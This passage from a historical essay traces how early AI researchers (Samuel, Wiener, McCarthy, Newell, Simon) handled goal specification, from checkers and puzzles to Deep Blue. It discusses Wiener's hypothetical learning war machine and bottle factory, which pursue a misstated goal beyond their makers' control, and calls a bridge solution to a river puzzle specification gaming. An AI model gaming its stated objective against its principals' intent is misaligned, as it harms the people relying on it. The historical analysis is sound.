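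Samuel thought that Alpha sometimes got stuck with a formula that no small change could improve, even though a very different formula would have been better, and that the reset freed it by changing the formula drastically. Sutton and Barto suggest that the reset may instead have freed Alpha from formulas that were consistent but had little to do with winning. They also describe the reset as something Samuel had to do himself, but in his paper it is a standing rule, and he mentions intervention by hand separately.

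Game results were a weak check on changes to the formula. An average game in the first series had 68 moves, of which about 20 led to changes, and all of them were judged by a single result. Some results were not real wins, because Samuel stopped unfinished games at 70 moves and judged who was ahead. He later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it, so that one lucky win would not be enough. A programming error disabled the copying during part of the second series.

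Sutton and Barto conclude that the program's real goal was to improve its piece advantage, which in checkers is highly correlated with winning. Piece advantage was a good proxy, but in an ending with two kings against one, the stronger side is already ahead in pieces, and the measure gives no guidance on how to trap the last king.

Although checkers has a clear win condition, Samuel's later work relied more on another standard, agreement with expert players. In 1959 he used the published games of checkers masters mainly to test the program. For each position he counted the legal moves that the program rated below the master's move (L) and those it rated above it (H), and calculated (L − H)/(L + H). If the program rated six moves below the master's and two above, the result was 4/8, or 0.5. He had deliberately avoided using expert knowledge to improve the program's play, but by 1967 he was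 using masters' games extensively to train it to agree with experts. Sutton and Barto judge that this version played much better than the 1959 one.

Samuel's program was still weaker than the masters. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail, though they drew a hurried game in person. According to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a page from the University of Alberta, the program's earlier win over Robert Nealey helped create the false impression that checkers was "solved", and researchers moved on to chess.

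### Wiener's war machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had sketched a chess program in 1948, was best known for founding cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago, and the journal *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he argued against the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His main evidence was IBM's checkers program, which could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

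He also noticed that the machine played the endgame weakly. He wrote that it used the same strategy throughout, and that a strategy suited to direct attack is no longer relevant when the board is nearly empty and the problem is to manoeuvre into position. He thought programmers could fix this by having the machine work out a separate policy for the endgame.

Wiener turned from checkers to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch an attack. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to practise on war games, and someone would have to write rules for who wins. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

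Wiener's other example was a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

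Speed made matters worse, because people usually get what they want by watching the results and changing course. They can't do this when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, so they need to check beforehand that they have given it the purpose they actually want and not, in Wiener's phrase, "a colorful imitation of it".

The evidence from checkers supports only part of this argument, that a program can learn to play in ways its author did not foresee and cannot match. Samuel still controlled the program that beat him, since he could stop it or change any number in it between games. The program was also pursuing the right purpose. Wiener relied on reasoning and imagined cases to argue that a badly stated purpose is dangerous. Checkers could not provide a real case because its rules define winning, whereas the rules of a war game only approximate what a country wants.

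Wiener stated this contrast more fully in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book whose preface is dated August 1963. He says that a game-playing machine could take over any function that has a "clear-cut, objective criterion of merit". Checkers and chess have one, because even when there is great doubt about how to win a game, there is "no doubt whatever as to whether it has been won or lost". Without such a criterion, he writes, an activity is like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. A machine cannot learn a successful policy for such an activity because success has no meaning there.

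Many activities that people would like to automate fall somewhere in between. People can judge whether someone has done them well, but cannot easily reduce that judgement to formal rules. Wiener's example was translation. One possible test is to have one machine translate a text from English into Danish and an independent machine translate it back, then ask an English speaker whether the result is equivalent to the original. Wiener considered this test necessary but not sufficient, because two machines that copied out the text unchanged would pass it. He did not expect linguists to produce adequate rules in the foreseeable future, and recommended that an expert translator correct the machine's work, as a schoolteacher corrects pupils.

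By the early 1960s, Wiener had looked closely at a checkers program and concluded that goals outside games are hard to state. The clear win condition in checkers helped him see that translation and war lacked one.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his reply. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and it has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put into a machine comes out of it. Its apparent intentions are those the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel wrote that anyone who believes otherwise believes either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

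This describes the checkers program accurately. The program played to gain pieces because Samuel had fixed the sign of one term. The rest of its scoring, such as the weight it gave to mobility, came from more than a thousand sets of adjustments in the second series, all made by a procedure that Samuel wrote. He had not foreseen the results, and the procedure did not require him to.

Samuel's reply is effective against some of what Wiener had said. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and he took seriously the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to rule mankind. If a machine would need a will of its own to do this, Samuel could fairly object that his program had none.

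But the war machine and the bottle factory don't need a will to do damage, because they do it by carrying out their instructions. Samuel's reply treats what a programmer specifies and what a programmer intends as the same thing, whereas Wiener's warning is about cases where they differ. In one such case, from Samuel's own paper, a programmer who wanted a program that wins at checkers but typed a minus sign by mistake would get one that learns to lose. Every "intention" of that program would come from the programmer, as Samuel says, even though the program did the opposite of what the programmer wanted.

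Samuel could notice a reversed sign in his checkers program within a game or two and correct it without any harm, but Wiener's general and factory owner might not get the same chance. Wiener stressed that a mistaken wish is most serious when nobody can tell how far the machine has fulfilled it until the end.

There is little evidence that Samuel held his position because he had spent years working on a game in which the specified goal is almost identical to the intended one. Wiener attributed the same view, that only what people put into a machine can come out, to "the man in the street", so people presumably didn't need experience programming checkers to hold it. Samuel also knew that a learning program could become skilful at the wrong task, since he had published the example of give-away checkers a year before he wrote the reply.

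Samuel did not change his mind. He moved to Stanford University after IBM and, according to the biographical page *Arthur Lee Samuel*, was still teaching there up to 1982. In March 1981 he sent P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, comments on an earlier paper by Wiener on automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article, which he thought showed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that Wiener had not lived to see how much good computers would do. In a draft, he wrote that he still felt strongly that Wiener's followers were doing science and civilization a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

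He also explained why automatic factories had been so slow to arrive. Wiener and most others in the early 1950s had underestimated how hard it was to connect a computer to the physical world, and above all how much even menial factory work depends on vision. This problem was separate from the worry about the bottle factory, which could ruin its owner even if its vision system worked perfectly.

Wiener and Samuel were closer on one point than Samuel acknowledged. Wiener had written in the earlier paper that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel called this conclusion still valid. That description would fit a machine that won a war on points but destroyed its own country because someone had defined victory carelessly.

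## 1956 to 1980: puzzles and the idea of a well-defined problem

Shannon and Samuel each cited a game's definite goal as one reason to work on it. The American mathematician John McCarthy made this property into a definition. His *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, written in 1952 and published in 1956, calls a problem *well-defined* if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run for ever.

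Sudoku qualifies, since a program can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits, but a request for a beautiful melody does not.

### From a convenience to a definition

McCarthy stated his definition in terms of Turing machines, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. Any test is a calculation that a Turing machine can carry out, so every well-defined problem can be written as a function f and a result r, where the task is to find an input n for which f(n) = r. For example, if f multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and r is 221, the solution is 13 and 17, and a single multiplication confirms it. If f is a program that checks proofs, the task is to find a proof.

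A machine can solve any such problem that has a solution by trying every candidate in turn. Because some tests never finish, the machine runs each one for a few steps at first and returns to it later for more. If no solution exists, the search never ends. McCarthy compares this method to looking for a proof "by checking in some order all possible English essays". The method also has no measure of how close a candidate comes to solving the problem.

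McCarthy recognized that some worthwhile problems were not well-defined. His definition excludes problems with more or less satisfactory answers if nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a better answer exists. In a 1982 commentary, he adds that the approach had not seemed promising even when he wrote the paper. It used no common-sense knowledge, and he spent most of his time on methods that did. He could not make those methods definite enough, so he "decided to explore this more limited domain".

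The definition soon reached other researchers. It appears in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which McCarthy wrote in 1955 with Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), a survey of the young field, Minsky usually supposes that each problem comes with "some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable". He notes that most experiments by then had dealt with such problems, in theorem-proving and games with precise rules. He considers them all trivial in one sense, because a blind search would eventually solve any that had a solution, but the practical difficulty was reducing the amount of search.

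Minsky also considers what a machine could do with less information about the goal. For example, a listener might be unable to say what makes a melody good but always able to pick the better of two. Minsky calls a device that makes such choices a comparator, and notes that it does not define a goal by itself because it never indicates that an attempt is good enough. If its choices are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, a machine can at least make progress and do its best in the time available. If they are inconsistent, the machine might keep returning to earlier attempts.

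Minsky's survey divides the field's work into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. None of these areas covers finding out what should count as a solution.

In the early 1960s McCarthy dropped the qualifier "well-defined" and defined a problem simply by the criterion for accepting a solution. Newell and Simon's *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* likewise said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. By these definitions, cheering up a friend is not a problem until someone specifies a test for success.

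### The General Problem Solver and the Tower of Hanoi

Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had written a chess program together, also built the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell and Simon described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). GPS kept its problem-solving method separate from the facts about any particular task, so one program could work on both logic and puzzles.

GPS uses *means-ends analysis*. It compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an action that would reduce it. If something blocks that action, GPS makes removing the obstacle a new goal and works on it the same way.

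The Tower of Hanoi shows how this works. As Skycak explains in *Solving Tower of Hanoi with General Problem Solver*, the puzzle starts with a stack of disks on one rod, the smallest at the top. The player must move the whole stack to another rod, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. Suppose there are three disks (large, medium and small) and three rods (A, B and C), and the player must move the stack from A to C.

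Before GPS can start, it needs five things, which Simon (1973) lists in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. For this puzzle they could be:

1. **A test for the goal:** all three disks are on rod C.
2. **Terms for describing a state:** the rod that each disk is on.
3. **Operators, meaning permitted actions, and their conditions:** a disk can move if no smaller disk is on the rod it leaves or the rod it goes to.
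4. **Differences to look for:** the large, medium or small disk is on the wrong rod.
5. **A table connecting differences to operators:** if a disk is on the wrong rod, move that disk.

The programmer also ranks the differences, and here the large disk comes first. GPS therefore begins by trying to move the large disk to C. The two smaller disks are in the way, so they must both go to B. To move the medium disk there, GPS first has to get the small disk out of the way. The only place for it is C, and GPS can make that move immediately.

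| Move | Rod A | Rod B | Rod C | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | large, medium, small | | | |
| 1. Small to C | large, medium | | small | Free the medium disk |
| 2. Medium to B | large | medium | small | Free the large disk |
| 3. Small to B | large | medium, small | | Clear rod C |
| 4. Large to C | | medium, small | large | Put the large disk in place |
| 5. Small to A | small | medium | large | Free the medium disk |
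| 6. Medium to C | small | | large, medium | Put the medium disk in place |
| 7. Small to C | | | large, medium, small | Put the small disk in place |

The puzzle takes at least seven moves. A cruder program might measure progress by counting the disks on rod C, but the necessary third move lowers that count from one to zero. GPS gets past this point because its ranking puts the large disk first. Whoever chose that ranking had already noticed that the smaller disks cannot stay on C until the large one is there. With the opposite ranking, GPS would start by putting the small disk on C, where it would block both of the others.

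GPS works out the sequence of moves, but people supply the goal, the operators, the differences and their ranking. Newell made a similar point about the whole field in an essay for Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science 1966 Research Review*. He wrote that every success so far had come from an investigator who chose a task, found a suitable "problem space" (a set of states and the operators that lead from one to another) and programmed a computer to search it. He thought researchers should be "mightily concerned about where the problem space comes from".

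One of Newell's examples is a game in which two players take turns to draw from blocks numbered 1 to 9. The first to hold three blocks that add up to 15 wins. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, because if the numbers go into a square with rows 2-9-4, 7-5-3 and 6-1-8, every winning set of three forms a line. The two versions have equally crisp goals, but they suggest different ideas. Someone who knows the grid can easily imagine playing in three dimensions, which probably would not occur to a player who knows only the blocks.

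The review's introduction applies the language of GPS to research. Researchers pick a goal, such as building a new programming language, but the goal is "only a surrogate" for the insight they want, and they have no reliable way to measure the difference between what they know and what they want to know. So the group that built GPS did not believe its own research goals were as well defined as the goal of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

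### Composing a fugue

The psychologist Walter Reitman, who worked at Carnegie alongside Newell and Simon, studied tasks whose goals are only partly stated. He called them *ill-defined* in *Heuristic Decision Procedures, Open Constraints and the Structure of Ill-Defined Problems* (1964). He and Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up the same theme in turn. The transcript ran to 150 pages, and Reitman drew on it to design Argus, a computer model of human thinking. According to Eamonn Bell's *On fugues and functionalism* (2020), Reitman's fullest discussion of the recording is in a chapter on creative problem solving in a 1965 book.

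In that book, as Simon quotes it, Reitman observes that the composer starts with one main requirement, that the result be a fugue. He calls this requirement an *open constraint* because it is incompletely specified. The composer fills it in while working, first dividing the fugue into an exposition, a development and a conclusion, then dividing the exposition into a theme and material to set against it, and so on. The choice of theme then limits what can accompany it.

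Everyone who solves the Tower of Hanoi ends with the same stack on the same rod, but two composers given the same request will write different fugues, and both can be right. A listener could check whether a fugue meets the requirements its composer adopted while writing it, but meeting those requirements would not make them good ones.

### Simon on chess, houses and battleships

Simon and William Chase compared chess to the fruit fly in 1973. That year Simon also argued against treating ill-defined tasks, which he called "ill structured", as a separate class. He described the boundary between them and well structured problems as "vague, fluid".

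His criteria for a well structured problem include McCarthy's test and add further requirements. The solver must be able to represent every state, every move and all the knowledge it might acquire. If the problem involves the outside world, the solver's predictions about that world must be completely accurate. All this must take only a practicable amount of computation.

Even chess fails to meet these criteria, because a real program can only estimate which move is best and must reconsider what to do after each unexpected reply. Simon concludes that chess is well structured "in the small", while a player considers one move, but ill structured "in the large", over a whole game. Theorem-proving can also fall short, because the solver may draw an analogy with a proof that was not part of the original problem. Simon writes that it is only a slight exaggeration to say that all problems are ill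 structured until someone formalizes them.

Simon then describes how people solve problems that are obviously ill structured. An architect may begin with a family's size and a budget but no definite test for a good house. When the architect turns to heating, he or she recalls the missing requirements or finds them in a handbook, for instance that the house must stay at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside. Choosing a heating system is now a fairly well structured problem. The architect finds requirements for other parts of the house in the same way.

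Simon's other example comes from Sir Oswyn Murray's account of how the British navy designed a battleship in the early 1920s. The navy's leaders outlined the speed, range, weapons and armour they wanted, and specialists worked on the engines, guns, torpedoes and signals. About fourteen departments helped settle the details. Each department's task looks well structured, even though the project as a whole satisfies none of Simon's criteria.

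Simon thought a machine could proceed similarly. A program like GPS would work on one well structured part at a time, while a second mechanism recognized features of the situation and retrieved new requirements from a large memory. He saw no reason to think this would need fundamentally new concepts.

### Who divides up the problem?

The battleship's specialists could work on separate parts because the navy had already divided the job among them. When their requirements conflicted, they met to find the compromises that would least reduce the value of the ship. A gunnery expert can calculate how much a gun weighs, and an engineer can calculate how much that weight will slow the ship. But whether the gun is worth the loss of speed depends on what the navy wants the ship for.

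An architect usually divides up the work alone, and Simon acknowledges the risks. A decision about one part can undo an earlier decision about another, and the architect may overlook some requirements. The finished house can then violate one of those requirements even if it passes every test the architect remembers to apply.

Simon expected a machine to do some of this dividing itself. He and John Hayes had built a program that read simple problems in English and converted them into a form that a solver like GPS could use. He also argued that real work remains after a problem has been given its structure. Otherwise, a person who had solved one puzzle would have no difficulty with the next puzzle of the same kind. But he agreed that much of the effort goes into structuring problems, and that existing programs lacked the large memory his scheme needed.

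With a larger memory, the architect would have some of the missing requirements, such as a comfortable room temperature, but still wouldn't know whether this particular family would give up a bedroom for a bigger garden. Simon is right that chess players have to manage with incomplete knowledge, but they never face a question like this, because the win condition in chess is fully specified and never changes.

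This objection doesn't refute Simon, because human architects have no perfect statement of the client's wishes either. They ask questions, show drawings and rely on experience. A machine that did this equally well could design a good house without a mechanical test for one. Simon sets aside the general problems of understanding language and perceiving the world, and his paper doesn't otherwise address how the machine would learn what the client wants.

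Simon also describes a "standard posture" in AI. Researchers considered only the idealized problem, and discussed only informally how it had been formulated and how well it matched the real one. He thought this a defensible strategy, common in many fields. Samuel had done much the same when he postponed economic problems with unclear rules. Simon's remark is good evidence that AI researchers routinely started from a problem someone had already formalized, and it shows that one of the field's leaders was aware of the habit and knew that the idealized problem differed from the real one.

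### A bridge upstream

In 1980 McCarthy showed that even a puzzle is less fully specified than it looks. The "Missionaries and Cannibals" section of his paper on common-sense reasoning discusses a puzzle AI researchers often used. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries.

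The computer scientist Saul Amarel had studied ways to represent the puzzle. In the representation McCarthy uses, three digits give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. If a missionary and a cannibal cross first, the state becomes 220. If the missionary then rows back, it becomes 321. There are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, which a computer can search almost instantly, and McCarthy gives a solution with 11 crossings. He was interested in how anyone gets from the English description to the three-digit representation.

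McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. When he excludes bridges, the person suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. After hearing the intended solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy thinks it would be cheating to add all these exclusions, since ordinary solvers manage without them.

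Using the bridge would get everyone across alive, which is the stated goal. It would be an excellent suggestion at a real river, but in a puzzle book it would be specification gaming, because the author wanted a sequence of boat trips.

McCarthy proposed a rule of reasoning called *circumscription* to capture what ordinary solvers take for granted. Under this rule, a solver assumes that the only things of a certain kind are those that the known facts require. Unlike ordinary logic, circumscription is *nonmonotonic*, meaning that new facts can remove old conclusions. A solver may conclude that the boat can cross the river, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that the boat has a leak.

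Let P(x) mean "x prevents the boat from crossing", and let A(P) stand for the known facts. For any property Φ that could take the place of P, circumscription adds the assumption:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if the facts would still hold with P replaced by Φ, and everything with property Φ also has property P, then only things with property Φ have property P. Here, P means preventing the boat from crossing. The puzzle includes no obstacle, so the facts still hold when Φ is a property that nothing has, and it follows that nothing prevents the boat from crossing. If the facts include a leak that prevents the crossing, Φ must apply to the leak, and it follows that the leak is the only obstacle.

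If a solver assumed that only the things mentioned in the puzzle existed, it would conclude that the boat had no oars. McCarthy avoids this by including the common-sense rule that people can use a boat to cross a river unless something prevents it, and then assuming as few obstacles as possible. Someone still has to write that rule and decide that obstacles are what to minimize.

Some critics suggested using probabilities instead, since a bridge is unlikely. McCarthy replied that people think of the normal interpretation before they consider a bridge, let alone how probable it is. He added that circumscription can serve as "a rule of inference" in a puzzle, because by convention a puzzle contains no unmentioned bridges. For someone standing on a real riverbank, it is only "a rule of conjecture", and it would be sensible to look upstream for a bridge.

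Minsky doubted that any kind of logic suited common sense. According to McCarthy's *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), Minsky used the example in a 1982 address that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions people might think of. McCarthy took this as a challenge. His *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984) presented a new version of circumscription that assumes as little abnormality as possible. A programmer can then write that a bird flies unless it is abnormal in that respect, and add ostriches and dead birds as abnormal cases when they come up.

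Such rules describe birds and boats, but to rule out the bridge when it really exists, a program would also need to know that the person who set the puzzle wanted boat trips, not just a safe crossing.

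## 1965 to 1997: chess as the fruit fly of AI

Alexander Kronrod headed the computing laboratory at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. When physicists there complained that chess was taking up computer time they wanted for their own calculations, he defended himself by calling chess the *Drosophila* of AI.

Accounts differ on when and how he made it. Ensmenger gives the year as 1965. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credited Kronrod "to the best of my recollection" and thought he probably made it in 1966, during a telegraph match between chess programs from Moscow and Stanford. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review for *Science*, McCarthy gave the year as 1965. *At the dawn of research in artificial intelligence and structured programming* (2025), the abstract of a talk about the institute, adds that the mathematicians also wanted a game on which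 to compare programmers from different countries, which would make chess in Moscow a benchmark as well as a testbed.

Brudno's *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* (2000) reports that Kronrod signed a letter defending a mathematician whom the authorities had put in an asylum for anti-Communist views. The Communist Party reprimanded Kronrod, and the physicists used the reprimand to force him out.

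Simon and Chase brought the fruit fly comparison into print in *Skill in Chess* (1973, reprinted 1988), but applied it to psychology rather than AI. Psychology, they wrote, needs "standard task environments around which knowledge and understanding can cumulate". Psychologists study chess to learn how people think, so even a program that wins is useful to them only if it resembles a human player, mistakes included.

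McCarthy used the comparison to answer colleagues who urged him to leave computer chess for something practical. He imagined someone telling Thomas Morgan in 1910 to do his genetics on elephants because they are far more useful than fruit flies.

### A ready-made scale

The chess culture that Ensmenger credits for the game's place in AI saved programmers a lot of work. Players had already recorded a century of games, openings and puzzles in a nearly machine-readable notation, in which "Be5" means a bishop moves to column e, row 5. Programmers could store standard openings in an "opening book" and test each change to a program on known positions. Correspondence chess had also accustomed people to opponents they never saw.

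The Elo rating system rests on one idea, according to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points. In the common version, a player rated x points above an opponent should score

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

of the available points, where a draw counts as half. A 200-point advantage gives 0.76. A program rated 1800 that plays ten games against opponents rated 2000 should therefore score about 2.4 points. If it scores 4, its rating rises.

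A win counts the same toward a program's rating whether the program understood the position, had the moves in its opening book or profited from the opponent's blunder. That is fair in a tournament, where the purpose is to find out who wins. But researchers who wanted to learn about thinking needed to know how the program had chosen its moves, which the rating didn't show.

Tournaments made the ratings public. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the first to beat a person in an official tournament. Brudno puts its record at three wins, three draws and twelve losses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) started annual tournaments for programs in 1970. It ran them for a quarter of a century, as Newborn (2020) recalls in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*.

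In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978 by playing quietly, waiting for the program to make aimless moves, and then attacking, a method Brudno sums up as "do nothing, but do it well". In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Ensmenger thinks the prize reinforced an already narrow focus on building machines that could defeat people.

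### Why the selective programs lost

The telegraph match between Moscow and Stanford was also a contest between Shannon's two methods. The American program, by Alan Kotok and McCarthy, was selective. It examined four moves for itself, three replies to each, two continuations at each of the next two turns, and one at each turn after that, so it searched only 48 lines, each eight half-moves deep. The Moscow program examined every legal move to a fixed depth. It drew the two games in which it searched three half-moves ahead and won the two in which it searched five. Brudno attributes the wins to American blunders. Kotok and McCarthy's program had screened out good moves before examining them.

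Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, had the same trouble. His selective program solved a position from one of his own games, in which White gives up a bishop and a knight for an attack that wins twelve moves later, but it missed checkmates in two in ordinary positions. When his team added a special rule for such mates, the program failed to capture undefended pieces. Botvinnik was used to explaining chess to strong players, who could see a mate in two without help.

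A technique called *alpha–beta pruning* made a full search take much less computation. In Shannon's example, which has nine positions to score, the program first finds that White's first move guarantees at least +1. If the first of Black's three replies to the second move scores −7, the program can skip the other two, because White will not choose a move that allows −7. The same happens with the third move if the program scores the −6 reply first. In that order, it scores five positions instead of nine and chooses the same move as full minimax.

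Alpha–beta also made bad guesses less harmful. Brudno imagines a routine that picks the right move four times in five. In a selective program, the fifth case is a blunder, which can lose the game. In a full search with alpha–beta, the routine only decides which moves to examine first, so a wrong guess just wastes some time. Because blunders lost tournament games, programmers sensibly favored full search.

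If each chess position has 36 legal moves, looking one half-move further ahead multiplies a minimax program's work by 36, or by about 6 when alpha–beta works at its best. Search depth therefore did not grow linearly with computer speed, although Ensmenger writes that minimax programs improved linearly with hardware. A computer that doubles in speed every 18 months takes about four years to become six times faster, enough to search one half-move deeper. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the program Belle, found that an extra half-move was worth about 200 rating points when versions of the program played one another, though a later experiment found smaller gains beyond seven half-moves. Thompson's figure suggests that faster computers alone would add about 50 points a year. The *Dr. Dobb's* article on chess as the *Drosophila* of AI put the actual rise at about 40 points a year over two decades.

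A team could show progress by running last year's program on this year's computer, which appealed strongly to researchers in a field that often missed its own targets. Programmers almost completely abandoned selective search after Chess 4.0, a full-search program from Northwestern University, won the ACM championship in the early 1970s.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue came from a group that began at Carnegie Mellon University and moved to IBM. The group's earlier machine, Deep Thought, beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988 and beat Levy 4–0 the next year. Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. In the rematch of May 1997, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. Kasparov resigned the sixth game after 19 moves and lost the match 3.5–2.5.

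*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 30 processors and 480 chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Ensmenger gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second. The paper gives that speed as typical for quiet positions, and reports an average of 126 million over the longer searches in the match. It also reports that a three-minute search covered every line to an average depth of 12.2 half-moves. Ensmenger's figure of 17 to 18 may include some of the lines that the machine followed further. The paper explains the machine's chips, search and evaluation function in some detail, though Ensmenger says that IBM never revealed how it worked to researchers' satisfaction.

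"Brute force", the usual name for searching everything, describes only part of how Deep Blue played. Campbell and his colleagues gave up about two half-moves of uniform depth so that it could look much further along forcing lines, such as a series of checks. Between the matches they spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed weaknesses that Kasparov exposed in 1996.

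Stored knowledge decided the last game. Kasparov chose an opening he rarely played and got two moves in the wrong order, which allowed a known sacrifice. The sacrifice was in Deep Blue's opening book, and Brudno says the machine would not have found it by searching. The win still counted in full, because the win condition did not depend on how the machine found its moves.

A six-game match is weak evidence of which player was stronger, so Regan rated the moves by comparing them with the choices of a later chess program. On that scale Deep Blue played at about 2850 and Kasparov at about 2585, well below his peak rating of 2851. The margins of error are around 200 points or more, and the method favours players who play like a computer, but the results suggest that Kasparov played below his usual standard against a very strong machine.

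Shannon had foreseen two responses to a strong chess machine, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already chosen one of them, which was to narrow the meaning of "thinking". Ensmenger quotes him as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." Hofstadter went on to compare computer chess to flying without flapping one's wings.

### Racing fruit flies

McCarthy's review appeared in *Science* a month after the match. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 "breeding racing Drosophila". There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

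McCarthy named three things that human players do and that programs would need to do for harder problems. People consider only promising moves. They recognize that a move that failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one, which an early Soviet program could also do. They also divide the board into regions, think about each separately, and consider how the regions interact. Programmers had dropped the first two because faster computers made them unnecessary for winning, and most programs of 1997 spent their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. To show the value of dividing the board, McCarthy imagined a chessboard 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He expected people to play almost as well on it as on a normal board, while programs could no longer search deeply.

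He had seen how faster computers could spoil a test. In 1974 Hans Berliner, a chess champion and computer scientist, published a position with many blocked pawns. White's king can walk around them on the left and capture a pawn from behind. Black's king cannot interfere because it has to guard against another White pawn that threatens to become a queen. The plan takes at most ten moves, and a person can find it without counting them. Berliner argued that a program looking five half-moves ahead would miss the plan and merely move its king towards the centre, so programs needed some form of overall strategy.

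In 1989 McCarthy asked several entrants in the world computer championship to try the position. Every program solved it in three to twenty seconds, but none had a strategy of the kind Berliner meant. They stored the positions they had already scored, and because only the two kings and one pawn could move, there were few to store. The position was a reasonable test of planning in 1974, but by 1989 a program could pass it by calculation.

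In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon insisted that a program should make good moves for the right reasons. Checkmate was as exact a goal in 1997 as in 1958, but a win had become weaker evidence about thinking. When nobody could build a strong program without borrowing from human players, a win suggested that the builders had understood something about how people play. Once hardware could supply the strength, tournament results became a poor proxy for that understanding, though they still brought prizes, publicity and ratings.

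Competition also discouraged researchers from sharing their methods. McCarthy divided the computer-chess community into sportsmen and businessmen, and thought neither had much reason to publish their methods. Brudno quotes a similar complaint from 1989 by two leading chess programmers, Mikhail Donskoy and Jonathan Schaeffer, that many teams held back new ideas to keep an advantage, so others had to rediscover them.

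The criticism that chess researchers pursued a proxy applies to those who presented victories as progress towards understanding intelligence. The Deep Blue team, however, set out to make a world-class player, so winning was its actual goal.

McCarthy wanted to change the scoring by holding tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical personal computers, so that programmers could win only with better ideas. Later results support his belief that champion-level play needed far less computing. Regan reports a 2014 experiment in which a chess program on a smartphone easily beat a program ten years older running on hardware fifty times as fast. Selective search had also returned, with modern programs examining most moves only briefly. But these programs use general rules about search to choose which moves to neglect, and Regan does not attribute the gains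 to anything like dividing the board or reasoning from similar positions. A limit on computation rewards efficiency, but programs can achieve it in ways that human players do not.

Ensmenger makes a larger claim, that the success of minimax in chess came to dominate AI and drew researchers away from more productive work. The evidence for this is weaker. Chess was AI's most famous experiment, but it does not seem to have dominated the field. Colleagues pressed McCarthy to leave chess. In the 1970s he told an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that a student's program for finding checkmates was relevant to recognizing complex patterns in general. The official asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, later explained the delay by saying that fewer researchers had taken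 up chess than he expected.

### Dreyfus and Brooks

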